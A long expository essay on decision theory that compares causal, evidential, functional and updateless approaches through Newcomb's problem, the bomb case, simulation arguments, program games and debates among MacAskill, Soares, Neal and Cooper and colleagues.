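Suppose the agent values its life at a trillion dollars, and the predictor tested how it would respond to seeing the bomb. A policy of taking Left when it sees the bomb costs the agent a trillionth of a dollar on average, since it will almost never see one, while a policy of taking Right costs it $100 nearly every time. Taking Right is the better policy only for an agent that values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

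In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski defends the recommendation on these grounds. He compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Demski thinks a decision problem includes the process that puts agents into it, and that one should judge a policy by how it does over that whole process. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent can still take Right and live, while a gambler who has lost has no choice left to make.

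MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities gives absurd results in other cases. For example, someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus has now tasted both and prefers hummus, but the earlier probabilities still favor avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by those probabilities is to eat whichever turns out to taste better, so an updateless agent takes hummus. Here, as with Dai's urn, the agent can respond to what it learns, and its policy agrees with ordinary updating. The two can recommend different actions when something else, such as a predictor, depends on how the agent would respond to an observation.

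Another commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulation saw. MacAskill says that the predictor forecast whether the agent would choose Left or Right, but he doesn't say what the simulated agent would see, so the case has the gap that MacDermott and colleagues warn about. Suppose the simulation saw no bomb. A sensible agent takes Left when it sees no bomb and Right when it sees one. The simulation of such an agent takes Left, so the predictor leaves out the bomb, and the agent saves $100. If the agent ever does see a bomb, the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion, and the agent pays $100 and survives. An updateless agent would follow this policy and never choose to burn. It would take Left in front of a bomb only if the predictor had tested its response to a bomb. MacAskill could add that detail, and his objection would then stand.

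### Does the agent pass up a sure gain?

In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares denies that his theory ever passes up a guaranteed payoff. A critic tells the hitchhiker at the cash machine that keeping the money is a sure gain. Soares replies that if the driver reads people correctly, being in the city and refusing to pay isn't a possible outcome. He compares it to being offered either a cookie or a bonk on the head, where you are also told that you will choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would make that information false, and the offer doesn't specify what would happen if you tried. In the hitchhiker's story, however, we know that people who wouldn't pay die in the desert, so the real comparison is between losing the fare and dying.

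He extends this to imperfect drivers by splitting the problem into cases. A driver who is right 99% of the time can be treated as one who reads the agent correctly 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Everyone agrees that the agent should refuse to pay a driver who tossed a coin. The theories differ only on a driver who read the agent correctly, and in that case an agent who would refuse is left in the desert.

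Carlsmith wondered whether an agent at the cash machine could accept all this and still refuse to pay. Since the agent is alive in the city, if it refuses, the driver must have tossed a coin, and in that case refusing is right. Soares answered that this treats the driver's reliability as something the agent's choice controls. An agent that reasoned this way would also expect to die if it were ever stranded in a desert again, and would pay to change how it decides before that happened.

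Carlsmith also suggested that the critic could drop the argument about guaranteed payoffs and say instead that the theory gets the facts wrong, because the agent is already in the city and walking away from the machine would not put the agent back in the desert. Carlsmith thought that a false claim about what would happen might be worse than a strange claim about what is rational. Soares accepted this as a legitimate objection to his actual position, though he thinks it is mistaken. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the transparent boxes, because the agent can see the million but FDT treats that observation as irrelevant.

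Soares's reply is strongest when the predictor is perfect, because a program that two-boxes when it sees a full box will then never face one. At 99% accuracy, one such program in a hundred does, and it gets $1,001,000. In MacAskill's case, the agent already sees the bomb and will burn if it takes Left. A defender of taking Left therefore can't dismiss that outcome as impossible, and has to argue, as Demski does, that the odds before the agent looked are the ones that matter.

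MacAskill would judge policies and acts separately. In his view, it can be best to be the sort of agent who pays the driver even though paying is irrational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes another compromise. It keeps the recommendations of theories like UDT, which Dai and others developed on the online forum LessWrong, but explains them as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. This explanation fits the hitchhiker, who was in the desert a few hours ago and badly wanted to be someone who would pay. It fits less well with a program that first runs when it reaches the boxes, because it has a programmer but no past self to cooperate with.

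## Might the decision-maker be the predictor's simulation?

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends two-boxing because the agent at the boxes can't affect the forecast. But if the predictor makes the forecast by running the agent's code, the simulated agent does affect it. The simulated agent considers the same two boxes with the same memories, so an agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it might be the simulation, CDT can recommend one-boxing without any change to its rule.

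### Which of the two is choosing?

In the 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines a player whose mind wanders in front of the boxes. The player remembers a summer camp, a counsellor and some hidden candy bars, counts 27 letters in the words for them, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson calls predicting such choices "you-complete" because it requires a copy of the player. The player couldn't confirm being the original with a pinch, because the copy would pinch itself too.

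Neal makes the same argument and finds it strange that earlier writers overlooked it. In 1979, for example, the philosopher David Lewis suggested predicting his own choice by making a replica of him and putting it in a replica of his situation, but he didn't ask whether he might be the replica.

Neal works out the payoffs on the assumption that the real agent and the simulation both want the real agent to have as much money as possible. Four situations are possible:

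| Who is choosing | What the other one does | One-boxing yields | Two-boxing yields | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real agent | One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| The real agent | Two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The simulation | One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The simulation | Two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The dominance argument no longer works, because two-boxing is better if the chooser is the real agent and one-boxing is better if it is the simulation. CDT therefore has to weigh the two possibilities. If they are equally likely, the advantage of one-boxing is

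0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this sum, because what one chooser causes doesn't depend on what the other does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends one-boxing, by $999,000 × R, where R is the accuracy. At 99% that is $989,010, and with a perfect predictor it is $999,000, twice CDT's figure. Neal explains that there are two choosers, and CDT counts what one of them brings about. EDT also counts what that chooser's choice indicates about the other.

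Here is a CDT agent that reasons like this:

```
def choose(observation):
    chance_simulated = 0.5
    if chance_simulated * 1000000 > (1 - chance_simulated) * 1000: return "one-box"
    return "two-box"
```

The third line compares 500,000 with 500, so the program returns "one-box". The predictor runs the program, sees this output, and fills the opaque box. When the program runs again at the boxes, it takes the million.

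Neal doesn't think this helps EDT. In his view, only a simulation could predict people almost perfectly, so a causal decision theorist can share the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor. He still takes both boxes against a predictor who sorts people into groups.

### What the argument assumes about the simulation

Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. This follows from functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Anyone who is conscious would then know they aren't the simulation, and CDT would recommend two-boxing again.

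That reply has a drawback, because the zombie would reason the same way. It too would conclude "I am conscious, so I am real" and take both boxes. The predictor would see this and leave the opaque box empty, so the real player, though right about being real, would get only $1,000.

The argument may apply even if the program isn't conscious. The code runs twice, once inside the predictor and once at the boxes, and nothing in its inputs distinguishes the two runs. That seems enough to justify the 0.5 in the second line, if a run of the code counts as a chooser.

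The simulation must also care about the real agent's money. Aaronson treats this as part of the problem. Neal considers a chooser who, if it is the simulation, doesn't care about the real agent. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it decides, so the choice matters to the chooser only if the chooser is real. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing and EDT one-boxing, for the usual reasons.

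Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about "me", and not about anyone who closely resembles them, would have no reason to care about their own future self. One could answer that my future self will remember what I do now, while the real agent won't remember anything the simulation did. A program is a simpler case because the programmer decides whose money counts. If the program valued only money that its own run could collect, the left side of its comparison would be zero and it would two-box.

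The argument can work even if the chooser is much more likely to be real than simulated. Let *s* be the chance that the chooser is the simulation. CDT recommends one-boxing when *s* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *s*) × $1,000, which is true when *s* is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. At 1%, the expected gain from one-boxing is $9,010. If the chooser is certain that it is real, though, *s* is zero and the argument fails.

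In the usual statement of the problem, the agent is told that the predictor has already filled the boxes. This can't give the real agent that certainty, because a good simulation is told the same thing, and in its case it is false. Neal grants that doubting whether the boxes have been filled might break the rules of the problem, in which case he thinks no genuine Newcomb's problem with human players could have a near-perfect predictor.

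An agent that knows others can simulate it so well might suspect that neither the game nor the money is real. Neal admits that this would be a major worry in practice, but he sets it aside.

### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

The argument is easiest to make when the predictor uses a simulation that is nearly always right. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the argument extends to other predictors. "Anthropics" here means reasoning about which of several observers one might be. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one with the best expected result, judged before the agent enters the situation.

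One of their predictors is right 75% of the time. To model it, they suppose it tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with a 50% chance. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The box is then full 75% of the time for a one-boxer and 25% for a two-boxer, so one-boxing yields $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000.

Only the real agent chooses if the coin lands heads, while both the real agent and the simulation choose if it lands tails. How probable should a chooser think heads is? The same question arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Experimenters put someone to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier waking. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she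 knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because on average a third of the wakings follow heads.

| Situation | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, real agent | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, real agent | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is as follows:

- Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250
- Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667, to the nearest dollar

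CDT recommends one-boxing under both halfing and thirding, but its recommendations can differ when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxing still yields $750,000 on average, and two-boxing now yields $650,000, so one-boxing is the better policy. Under thirding, CDT still recommends one-boxing, which comes out $66,667 ahead. Under halfing, one-boxing comes out $50,000 behind ($250,000 − $300,000), so CDT recommends two-boxing and does worse on average.

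Thirding gets this right because it weights each situation by how often choosers are in it. With this predictor there are 1.5 choosers on average, and 1.5 × $66,667 is $100,000, the full difference between the two policies. In the original version, 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version in 1997: if every part of the world that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it, a thirding CDT agent can follow the best policy *ex ante* without wanting to deviate.

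### Three simulations and eight cents

Suppose an agent randomises, one-boxing with probability *p*. If the predictor runs a single simulation that randomises in the same way, the agent gets $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. As Aaronson points out, this is highest when *p* is 1, so randomising doesn't help.

Neal shows that randomising can help slightly if the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. At least two of the three one-box with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, so the average payoff is

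$1,000,000 × (3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³) + $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

The expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when *p* is about 0.99983. About one time in 6,000, the real agent takes both boxes and collects an extra $1,000, which is worth about 17 cents on average. Two simulations two-box in the same game much less often, and that risk costs only about 8 cents. Overall, the agent gains about 8 cents over always one-boxing.

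A chooser inside the problem reaches the same answer. There is a 1/4 chance that it is the real agent and a 3/4 chance that it is one of the simulations. A simulation's choice makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983, so an agent that expects all its instances to randomise at that rate has no reason to prefer either choice. It would want to two-box more often if *p* were slightly higher, and one-box more often if *p* were slightly lower.

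Neal takes the eight cents to refute the idea that the real agent and the simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. He sees them as separate choosers who do best when they occasionally choose differently. His argument refutes the claim that their choices must match, but it doesn't count against functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent's decision function could return "one-box with probability 0.99983". Every instance would then follow the same rule but make its own random draw, so the FDT agent would also collect the eight cents.

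The formula also shows a weakness in the simulation argument. If the agent is certain that every instance will two-box, *p* is 0 and one-boxing comes out $250 worse than two-boxing, because no single simulation can change the majority. The agent therefore two-boxes and gets $1,000. If the agent is certain that every instance will one-box, one-boxing again comes out $250 worse, so the agent wants to switch to two-boxing.

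A deterministic program can't randomise, so these are the only two possibilities, and CDT recommends two-boxing in both. Neal notes that running several simulations that are bound to agree makes no sense, but a predictor might run the code three times to guard against hardware faults. CDT would then recommend two-boxing, even though it recommends one-boxing when the predictor runs the same code once. FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, because changing what the function returns changes the result of every run.

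### Which forecasts can simulations imitate?

Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor by what they call a dependence function. In Newcomb's problem, this function, F(*p*), gives the chance that the box is full if the agent one-boxes with probability *p*:

- One perfect simulation: F(*p*) = *p*
- The 75% predictor: F(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*
- The majority of three simulations: F(*p*) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

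They prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce F exactly only if F is a polynomial and both F(*p*) and 1 − F(*p*) can be written as sums of products of *p* and 1 − *p*, with no minus signs between the terms. All three predictors above meet this condition.

No number of simulations can produce a predictor with F(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*), which always fills the box for an agent that one-boxes half the time and never fills it for an agent that always two-boxes. If the predictor runs ten simulations of the agent that one-boxes half the time, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten will two-box, exactly as they would if the agent always two-boxed. The predictor must then leave the box empty, so it can't be certain to fill the box for the agent that randomises.

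Where simulations can reproduce F, the best policy *ex ante* is one that a thirding CDT agent can follow without wanting to deviate. For other functions, Cooper and colleagues offer two approximations. If F is continuous (it has no sudden jumps), models with enough simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some CDT policies in these models approach the best policies in the original problem as the number of simulations grows. If F is differentiable (it has a definite slope everywhere), the simulations need to match it only near the policy the agent expects to follow, because CDT considers changing one act at a time while holding that expected policy fixed.

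Their general rule, "generalised generalised thirding", removes the simulations and applies whenever F is differentiable. The agent gives some probability to being the forecast itself, and that probability depends on how strongly the forecast responds to small changes in the agent's policy. With the 75% predictor, now modelled without a coin, an agent can give itself a 1/2 chance of being the forecast. If it is the forecast, one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. The advantage of one-boxing is then 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $249,500.

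The rule can cover cases that defeat the simple argument. If Andy knew that the predictor had simulated him only in rooms of other colours, as in Yudkowsky's example, he could look at the wall and be sure that he was real. Cooper and colleagues see the same difficulty in the case of twins who wear different-coloured shoes. Their solution is to let an agent give some probability to being something that doesn't see what the agent sees.

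But these probabilities become hard to regard as beliefs about where the agent is, because the rule permits infinitely many weights. With another permitted weight for the 75% predictor, the chance of being the forecast is 2/3, and one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by only 25 percentage points, so its advantage is now $166,333. CDT gives the same advice with any permitted weight, but the agent's situation doesn't determine whether its chance of being the forecast is 1/2 or 2/3. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good policies, and a belief that one can set almost at will doesn't justify them much.

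The theorems also don't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. They show that the best policy is one the agent would be content to follow, but there can be others. With three simulations, always two-boxing was one of the others. In an example about a prisoner and her twin, Cooper and colleagues find three policies the prisoner would be content to follow. One of them, cooperating about 36% of the time, is the worst policy available to her.

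### The poisoned wine

The method can fail completely if F jumps. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, the predictor poisoned the wine if it forecast that the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100.

If the agent drinks with probability *p*, its average payoff is −100*p*, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be safe. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the forecast, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking, and the agent can't stick to the best policy.

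Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable choice of self-locating beliefs avoids this. They require only that the agent give some probability to being an exact copy of itself that exists, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. Choosing a whole policy in advance, as updateless decision theory does, solves the problem, since 0 is better than −100*p*.

Jumps like this matter when the predictor reads code, because a reader can see an instruction to drink once in a billion cases, while a predictor who only runs the code a thousand times will almost certainly miss it. Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises also creates a jump, because F is 1 if the agent always one-boxes and 0 if it does so with any lower probability. None of the positive theorems applies to a predictor who follows this rule.

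### One choice with two effects, or two choices with one effect each?

The simulation argument and FDT recommend one-boxing for different reasons. As Cooper and colleagues explain, each chooser in the simulation argument affects either the forecast or what happens at the boxes, but not both. In FDT, a single output determines both, because of the subjunctive dependence between the predictor's computation and the agent's. With a perfect predictor, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore $999,000 under FDT, but $499,500 for each of the two choosers under CDT.

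In the simulation argument, the predictor reads the simulation's output and then fills the box or leaves it empty, which is ordinary cause and effect. An advantage of the argument is that it doesn't require us to consider what would happen if a mathematical function returned a different value, so someone persuaded by Schwarz's objections to impossible suppositions could accept it.

The argument also works when the boxes are transparent. In Drescher's version, the predictor tests how the agent responds to a full box, so an agent that sees the million may be the one in the test. If it thinks there is an even chance of that, one-boxing is again better by $499,500 under CDT.

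In MacAskill's bomb case, CDT can support either choice, depending on which one the agent expects to make. Suppose the predictor simulated the agent's response to seeing the bomb. An agent that expects to take Left will almost never face a real bomb, so if it sees one, it is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left keeps a bomb out of the real agent's box. An agent that expects to take Right will see a real bomb about as often as a simulated one. Taking Left would then carry about an even chance of burning to death, so it prefers to pay $100 and take Right. FDT as MacAskill describes it, by contrast, recommends Left.

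### Duplicates that may not count, and predictors who run nothing

Simulating a person may be impossible, but a predictor can easily duplicate an AI that runs on an ordinary digital computer. Neal still hesitates to apply his argument to AI systems, because it isn't clear that running the original and the duplicate in identical artificial surroundings produces two conscious beings rather than one. If there are two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also contains two. If there is only one, he asks whether barely visible differences in colour between the two environments would be enough to make two.

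CDT's expected-value calculation depends on what the duplicate is. If the duplicate is a second chooser, one-boxing is better by $499,500. If the original and the duplicate are a single chooser in two places, one choice determines both the prediction and which boxes are taken, so one-boxing is better by $999,000. FDT gives the same figure, but here CDT reaches it through ordinary causation. If the duplicate isn't a chooser at all, two-boxing is better by $1,000.

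The question is harder when the predictor makes the forecast without running the program. In the comments on Aaronson's post, one reader objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that a player could base that choice on any memory or feeling, so a predictor who can foresee it must be able to foresee everything else about the player. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited powers of calculation, can base a choice on just anything. Aaronson then made the narrower claim that the predictor must reproduce anything that might affect the choice, and so creates another instance of the player at least at the moment of choosing.

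Even the narrower claim is doubtful for short programs. In the program with the variable "chance_simulated", a predictor can see that both sides of the comparison are multiplied by 0.5 and that 1,000,000 is more than 1,000. It can then forecast one-boxing without multiplying anything or running the code, so no instance of the program has deliberated inside the predictor. An agent that knew the predictor worked like this should set "chance_simulated" to 0, which would make it two-box. The predictor would read the 0 and leave the box empty.

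A further comment on the post extends this worry to people. If the simulation argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a player knew and accepted it instead of running a simulation. The player then couldn't be a simulation, and CDT would favor two-boxing. Aaronson answered with a joke about how brutal the predictor business is. But the difficulty is serious, because the more firmly an agent relies on the argument, the less a predictor needs to simulate that agent.

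Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates the agent. They argue that whether to count something as a copy of oneself might depend only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction always matches what the agent does. Aaronson similarly defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour.

This still supports one-boxing against a predictor who only reads the code, but it gives up the idea that made the argument persuasive, that someone inside the predictor is really deliberating. It also applies to far more than predictors who read code. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the forecast comes to depend on the agent's policy, and they judge policies as EDT does, by what one should expect on learning that the agent has them. By that standard, one-boxing is the best policy even against a predictor who bases the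 forecast on the agent's genes. To follow that policy, a CDT agent would have to assign some probability to being a forecast made from its DNA at birth.

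## Does the choice belong to whoever wrote the code?

A causal decision theorist doesn't need to wonder whether she is a simulation if her part in the game ends before the prediction. Suppose a programmer writes the agent's code and submits it. The predictor reads the code and fills the boxes, the program runs and takes one box or both, and the programmer keeps the money. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value under CDT is $990,000 for submitting a program that one-boxes and $11,000 for submitting one that two-boxes.

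These figures are the same as EDT's in the original problem, but here they follow from ordinary cause and effect, because the predictor reads the code before filling the boxes. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend submitting a one-boxing program. This might seem to show that the programmer was the decision-maker all along, and that asking what the program should do makes no more sense than asking what a thermostat should do.

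But a program can contain reasoning of its own. Suppose the programmer doesn't know which problems her program will meet, so she has it apply CDT to each one as it comes. In Newcomb's problem, that amounts to this:

```
def choose(observation):
    chance_full = 0.99
    if chance_full * 1000000 > chance_full * 1000000 + 1000: return "one-box"
    return "two-box"
```

The comparison on the third line fails whatever number is on the second, so the program takes both boxes and earns $11,000 on average. It assigns no probability to being the predictor's simulation, which is correct because this predictor only reads the code. A programmer who followed CDT and expected Newcomb's problem would never submit this program, even though the program also follows CDT.

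She could also write a program that earns more than one that always one-boxes. Suppose there are many rounds, and in some of them a coin toss, rather than the predictor, determines whether the opaque box is filled. If the program's input reveals which kind of round it is in, the best program one-boxes in the predictor rounds and two-boxes in the coin rounds, where two-boxing averages $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000.

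Now suppose she has submitted a one-boxer and the predictor has filled the boxes, but the computer breaks down and the organisers ask her to choose by hand. CDT recommends taking both boxes, which is worth $991,000 on average, because the predictor forecast what her code would do rather than what she would do. Submitting the code was worth so much only because the predictor could rely on the program to run as written.

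### Before or after the predictor looks

CDT's advice to the programmer depends on when she acts. Suppose the predictor copies her code on Monday and uses that copy to fill the boxes on Wednesday. If she can edit the program on Tuesday, her edit can't affect the prediction, so CDT recommends turning the program into a two-boxer. If Monday's version was a one-boxer, the edit raises her average from $990,000 to $991,000. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. According to CDT, a programmer who can change the code before it is copied should make it cooperate, but one who can change only one of the two players afterwards should make that player defect.

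This limits what a CDT agent can achieve by rewriting itself. If the agent foresees a problem like Newcomb's, CDT recommends that it stop following CDT, but the rewritten agent is not an FDT agent. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, an agent that rewrites itself at a certain time will afterwards choose whatever would have been best to commit to at that time, judged by causal effects. It will one-box if the predictor examines it after the rewrite, but it will still two-box if the predictor is working from an older copy of its code.

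Their example is "retro blackmail". A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher has the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it can never pay. An agent whose original code would lead it to make this change is safe, because the researcher can foresee that it won't pay.

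A CDT agent turns the change down because it reasons that the researcher is studying a separate instance, which it can't influence. If that instance would leave itself unchanged and pay, the virus will come anyway, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of this would give up $49 million to prevent the change.

Cooper and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. Throughout the agent's life, CDT then recommends committing to two-boxing. It would recommend one-boxing only to someone who could choose the agent's genes beforehand.

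Calling the programmer the decision-maker ends the dispute between CDT and its rivals only when the predictor's evidence begins with the code. Suppose instead that the predictor studied the programmer last week, predicted which program she would submit, and filled the boxes before she started typing. She is now in Newcomb's original problem, except that she submits a program instead of choosing boxes herself. CDT recommends submitting a program that two-boxes, and if she does, she will probably get $1,000. CDT and its rivals disagree about her choice just as they did about the program's.

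### Games between programs

Game theorists study a version with several programmers. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get $2 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other player gets nothing. In the ordinary game, defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does. In the program game, a player can submit this:

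```
def choose(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code: return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The program cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text. If both players submit it, both get $2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

The players in this theory are the people who submit the programs. The theory does not address what it would be rational for a program to return once it is running. FDT is unnecessary here because each player's program takes the other player's text as input, so that text causally affects the program's output. The predictor in the code-submission version of Newcomb's problem works like one of these programs, taking code as input and returning "fill" or "leave empty".

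Comparing the programs' text is fragile because one extra space in either program makes both defect. A sturdier program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem implies that two such programs will find their proofs and cooperate.

Another design avoids proofs. It cooperates with some probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against this one, then returns the same answer. Two of these programs call each other for about 100 runs on average, until one cooperates without running the other and each earlier run returns that answer. Against this design, a program that always defects gets $3 one time in a hundred and $1 otherwise, an average of $1.02, so its author would have done better to write one that cooperates.

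All of this cooperation is available to players who follow CDT, provided that each submits a program before the other's program reads it.

### What to do and what to build

The programmer decides what kind of agent to build, while the agent at the boxes decides what to do. CDT can give the two of them opposite advice. In an ordinary version of the blackmail case, the researcher reads the agent's current code before deciding whether to release the virus. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT also recommends building agents that refuse, because the researcher would leave them alone.

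In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse a criterion of rightness, the standard an act has to meet, with a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thought about nothing else would lose to one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. The main evidence for FDT is that agents who use it do well, which is evidence about a procedure. If that is all FDT offers, it doesn't compete with CDT, and one could accept FDT about what to build and CDT about what to do. Some people who favour CDT say they wouldn't build an AI system that always followed it.

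MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because the best one depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. Suppose a long-dead predictor has filled her boxes. If MacAskill didn't know what was in the opaque box, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, since she would then get an extra $1,000. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He is glad to rely on rules of thumb himself, because no human brain could do the calculations that any of these theories requires for every choice.

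Defenders of FDT reply that their theory does recommend an act, since it tells an agent who is already at the boxes to take only one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent needs no earlier commitment, because it can adopt the best disposition on the spot. Some defenders also deny that building an agent and acting are different in kind. In their view, a person programming an AI, an AI programming another AI, and someone settling today how to choose tomorrow are all handing a decision to a process that will run later. They argue that the standards for a good process should not depend on whether it runs in a brain or on a chip, just as the rules of addition are the same for a person and a calculator.

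That last argument shows that people and programs should meet the same standard, but not which standard. MacAskill could agree and say that, for both, taking both boxes is the right act while one-boxing is the right disposition to have.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, gives a reason to join the two questions. Greene considers a decision practically rational if it is of a kind that reliably produces what the agent values, given the agent's beliefs. Rational people should then predictably do better, in general, than irrational people with equally accurate beliefs. Standard decision theory breaks this link because it favours the present, ranking options by how things stand at the moment of choice. Greene's alternative, "inceptive maximization", is to find the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning and act on it now. An agent facing the boxes should then do what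 a good programmer would have programmed it to do, even if it never had a programmer.

Greene's rule has to specify when the beginning is. If we rank plans by their causal effects, the rule favours one-boxing when the beginning is just before the predictor reads the code, and two-boxing when it is just after. If the predictor goes by DNA, the rule favours two-boxing even when the beginning is birth, because the DNA is already fixed by then.

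MacAskill would apply CDT separately to the act and to the program. His "global" version says that the right act, character trait, rule or anything else one can evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. The right act at the boxes is to take both, but the right program to submit is still a one-boxer, so the programmer acts rightly by writing code that will act wrongly. As with the hitchhiker, MacAskill sees no contradiction, because one verdict concerns the act and the other concerns the program.

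This position is easier to accept for the programmer, who only has to act on the verdict about programs, than for a person at the boxes, who can act on only one of the verdicts. Under global CDT, she should take both boxes while wishing she were someone who wouldn't. Whether that is a defect in the theory or just bad luck for her depends on how much it matters what people who take both boxes earn.

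### Why aren't you rich?

One-boxers ask why, if taking both boxes is rational, the people who do it leave with $1,000 while the others leave with $1 million. Gibbard, Harper and David Lewis answered that the problem is set up to give rational people less money, so their smaller winnings are not evidence that they chose irrationally.

In *Why one-box?*, an online dialogue, the two-boxer accepts that one-boxers are the winning kind of agent but says that two-boxing is still the winning decision, because a decision deserves credit only for what it causes. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. They gain $980,000 from finding the opaque box full 99% of the time instead of 1%, and lose $1,000 by leaving the other box behind. The two-boxer attributes the gain to the kind of agent one-boxers already were when the predictor looked, and only the loss to their decision.

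A commenter replies that people can't make decisions that are inconsistent with the kind of agent they are, so nobody can combine a one-boxer's past with a two-boxer's decision. For programs, this is true only if nobody edits the code. The programmer who edited her program on Tuesday did combine the two. Other one-boxers raise the stakes by replacing the million with the life of the player's daughter, and find it absurd to let her die over how to divide the credit. But two-boxers can reply that they too would do anything that could save her, and that the choice at the boxes can't affect whether she lives.

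Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could pay everyone who follows it and punish everyone else, but that would be no reason to adopt it. In Newcomb's problem, "one-box" comes before "two-box", so an alphabetical agent would earn as much as an FDT agent.

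Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor responds to what agents will do and not to how they decide. A short program that only returns "one-box" would find the same amount in the opaque box as a longer one that compares two sums and then one-boxes. A predictor who read the code and paid only programs that contained a comparison would be unfair. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) does worse than a rival theory.

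Yudkowsky and Soares admit this definition of fairness isn't precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents with other theories may win. The punishment depends only on what each player does, so the definition seems to count the game as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares think the proper comparison would punish a CDT agent for doing what its own copy does, but they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

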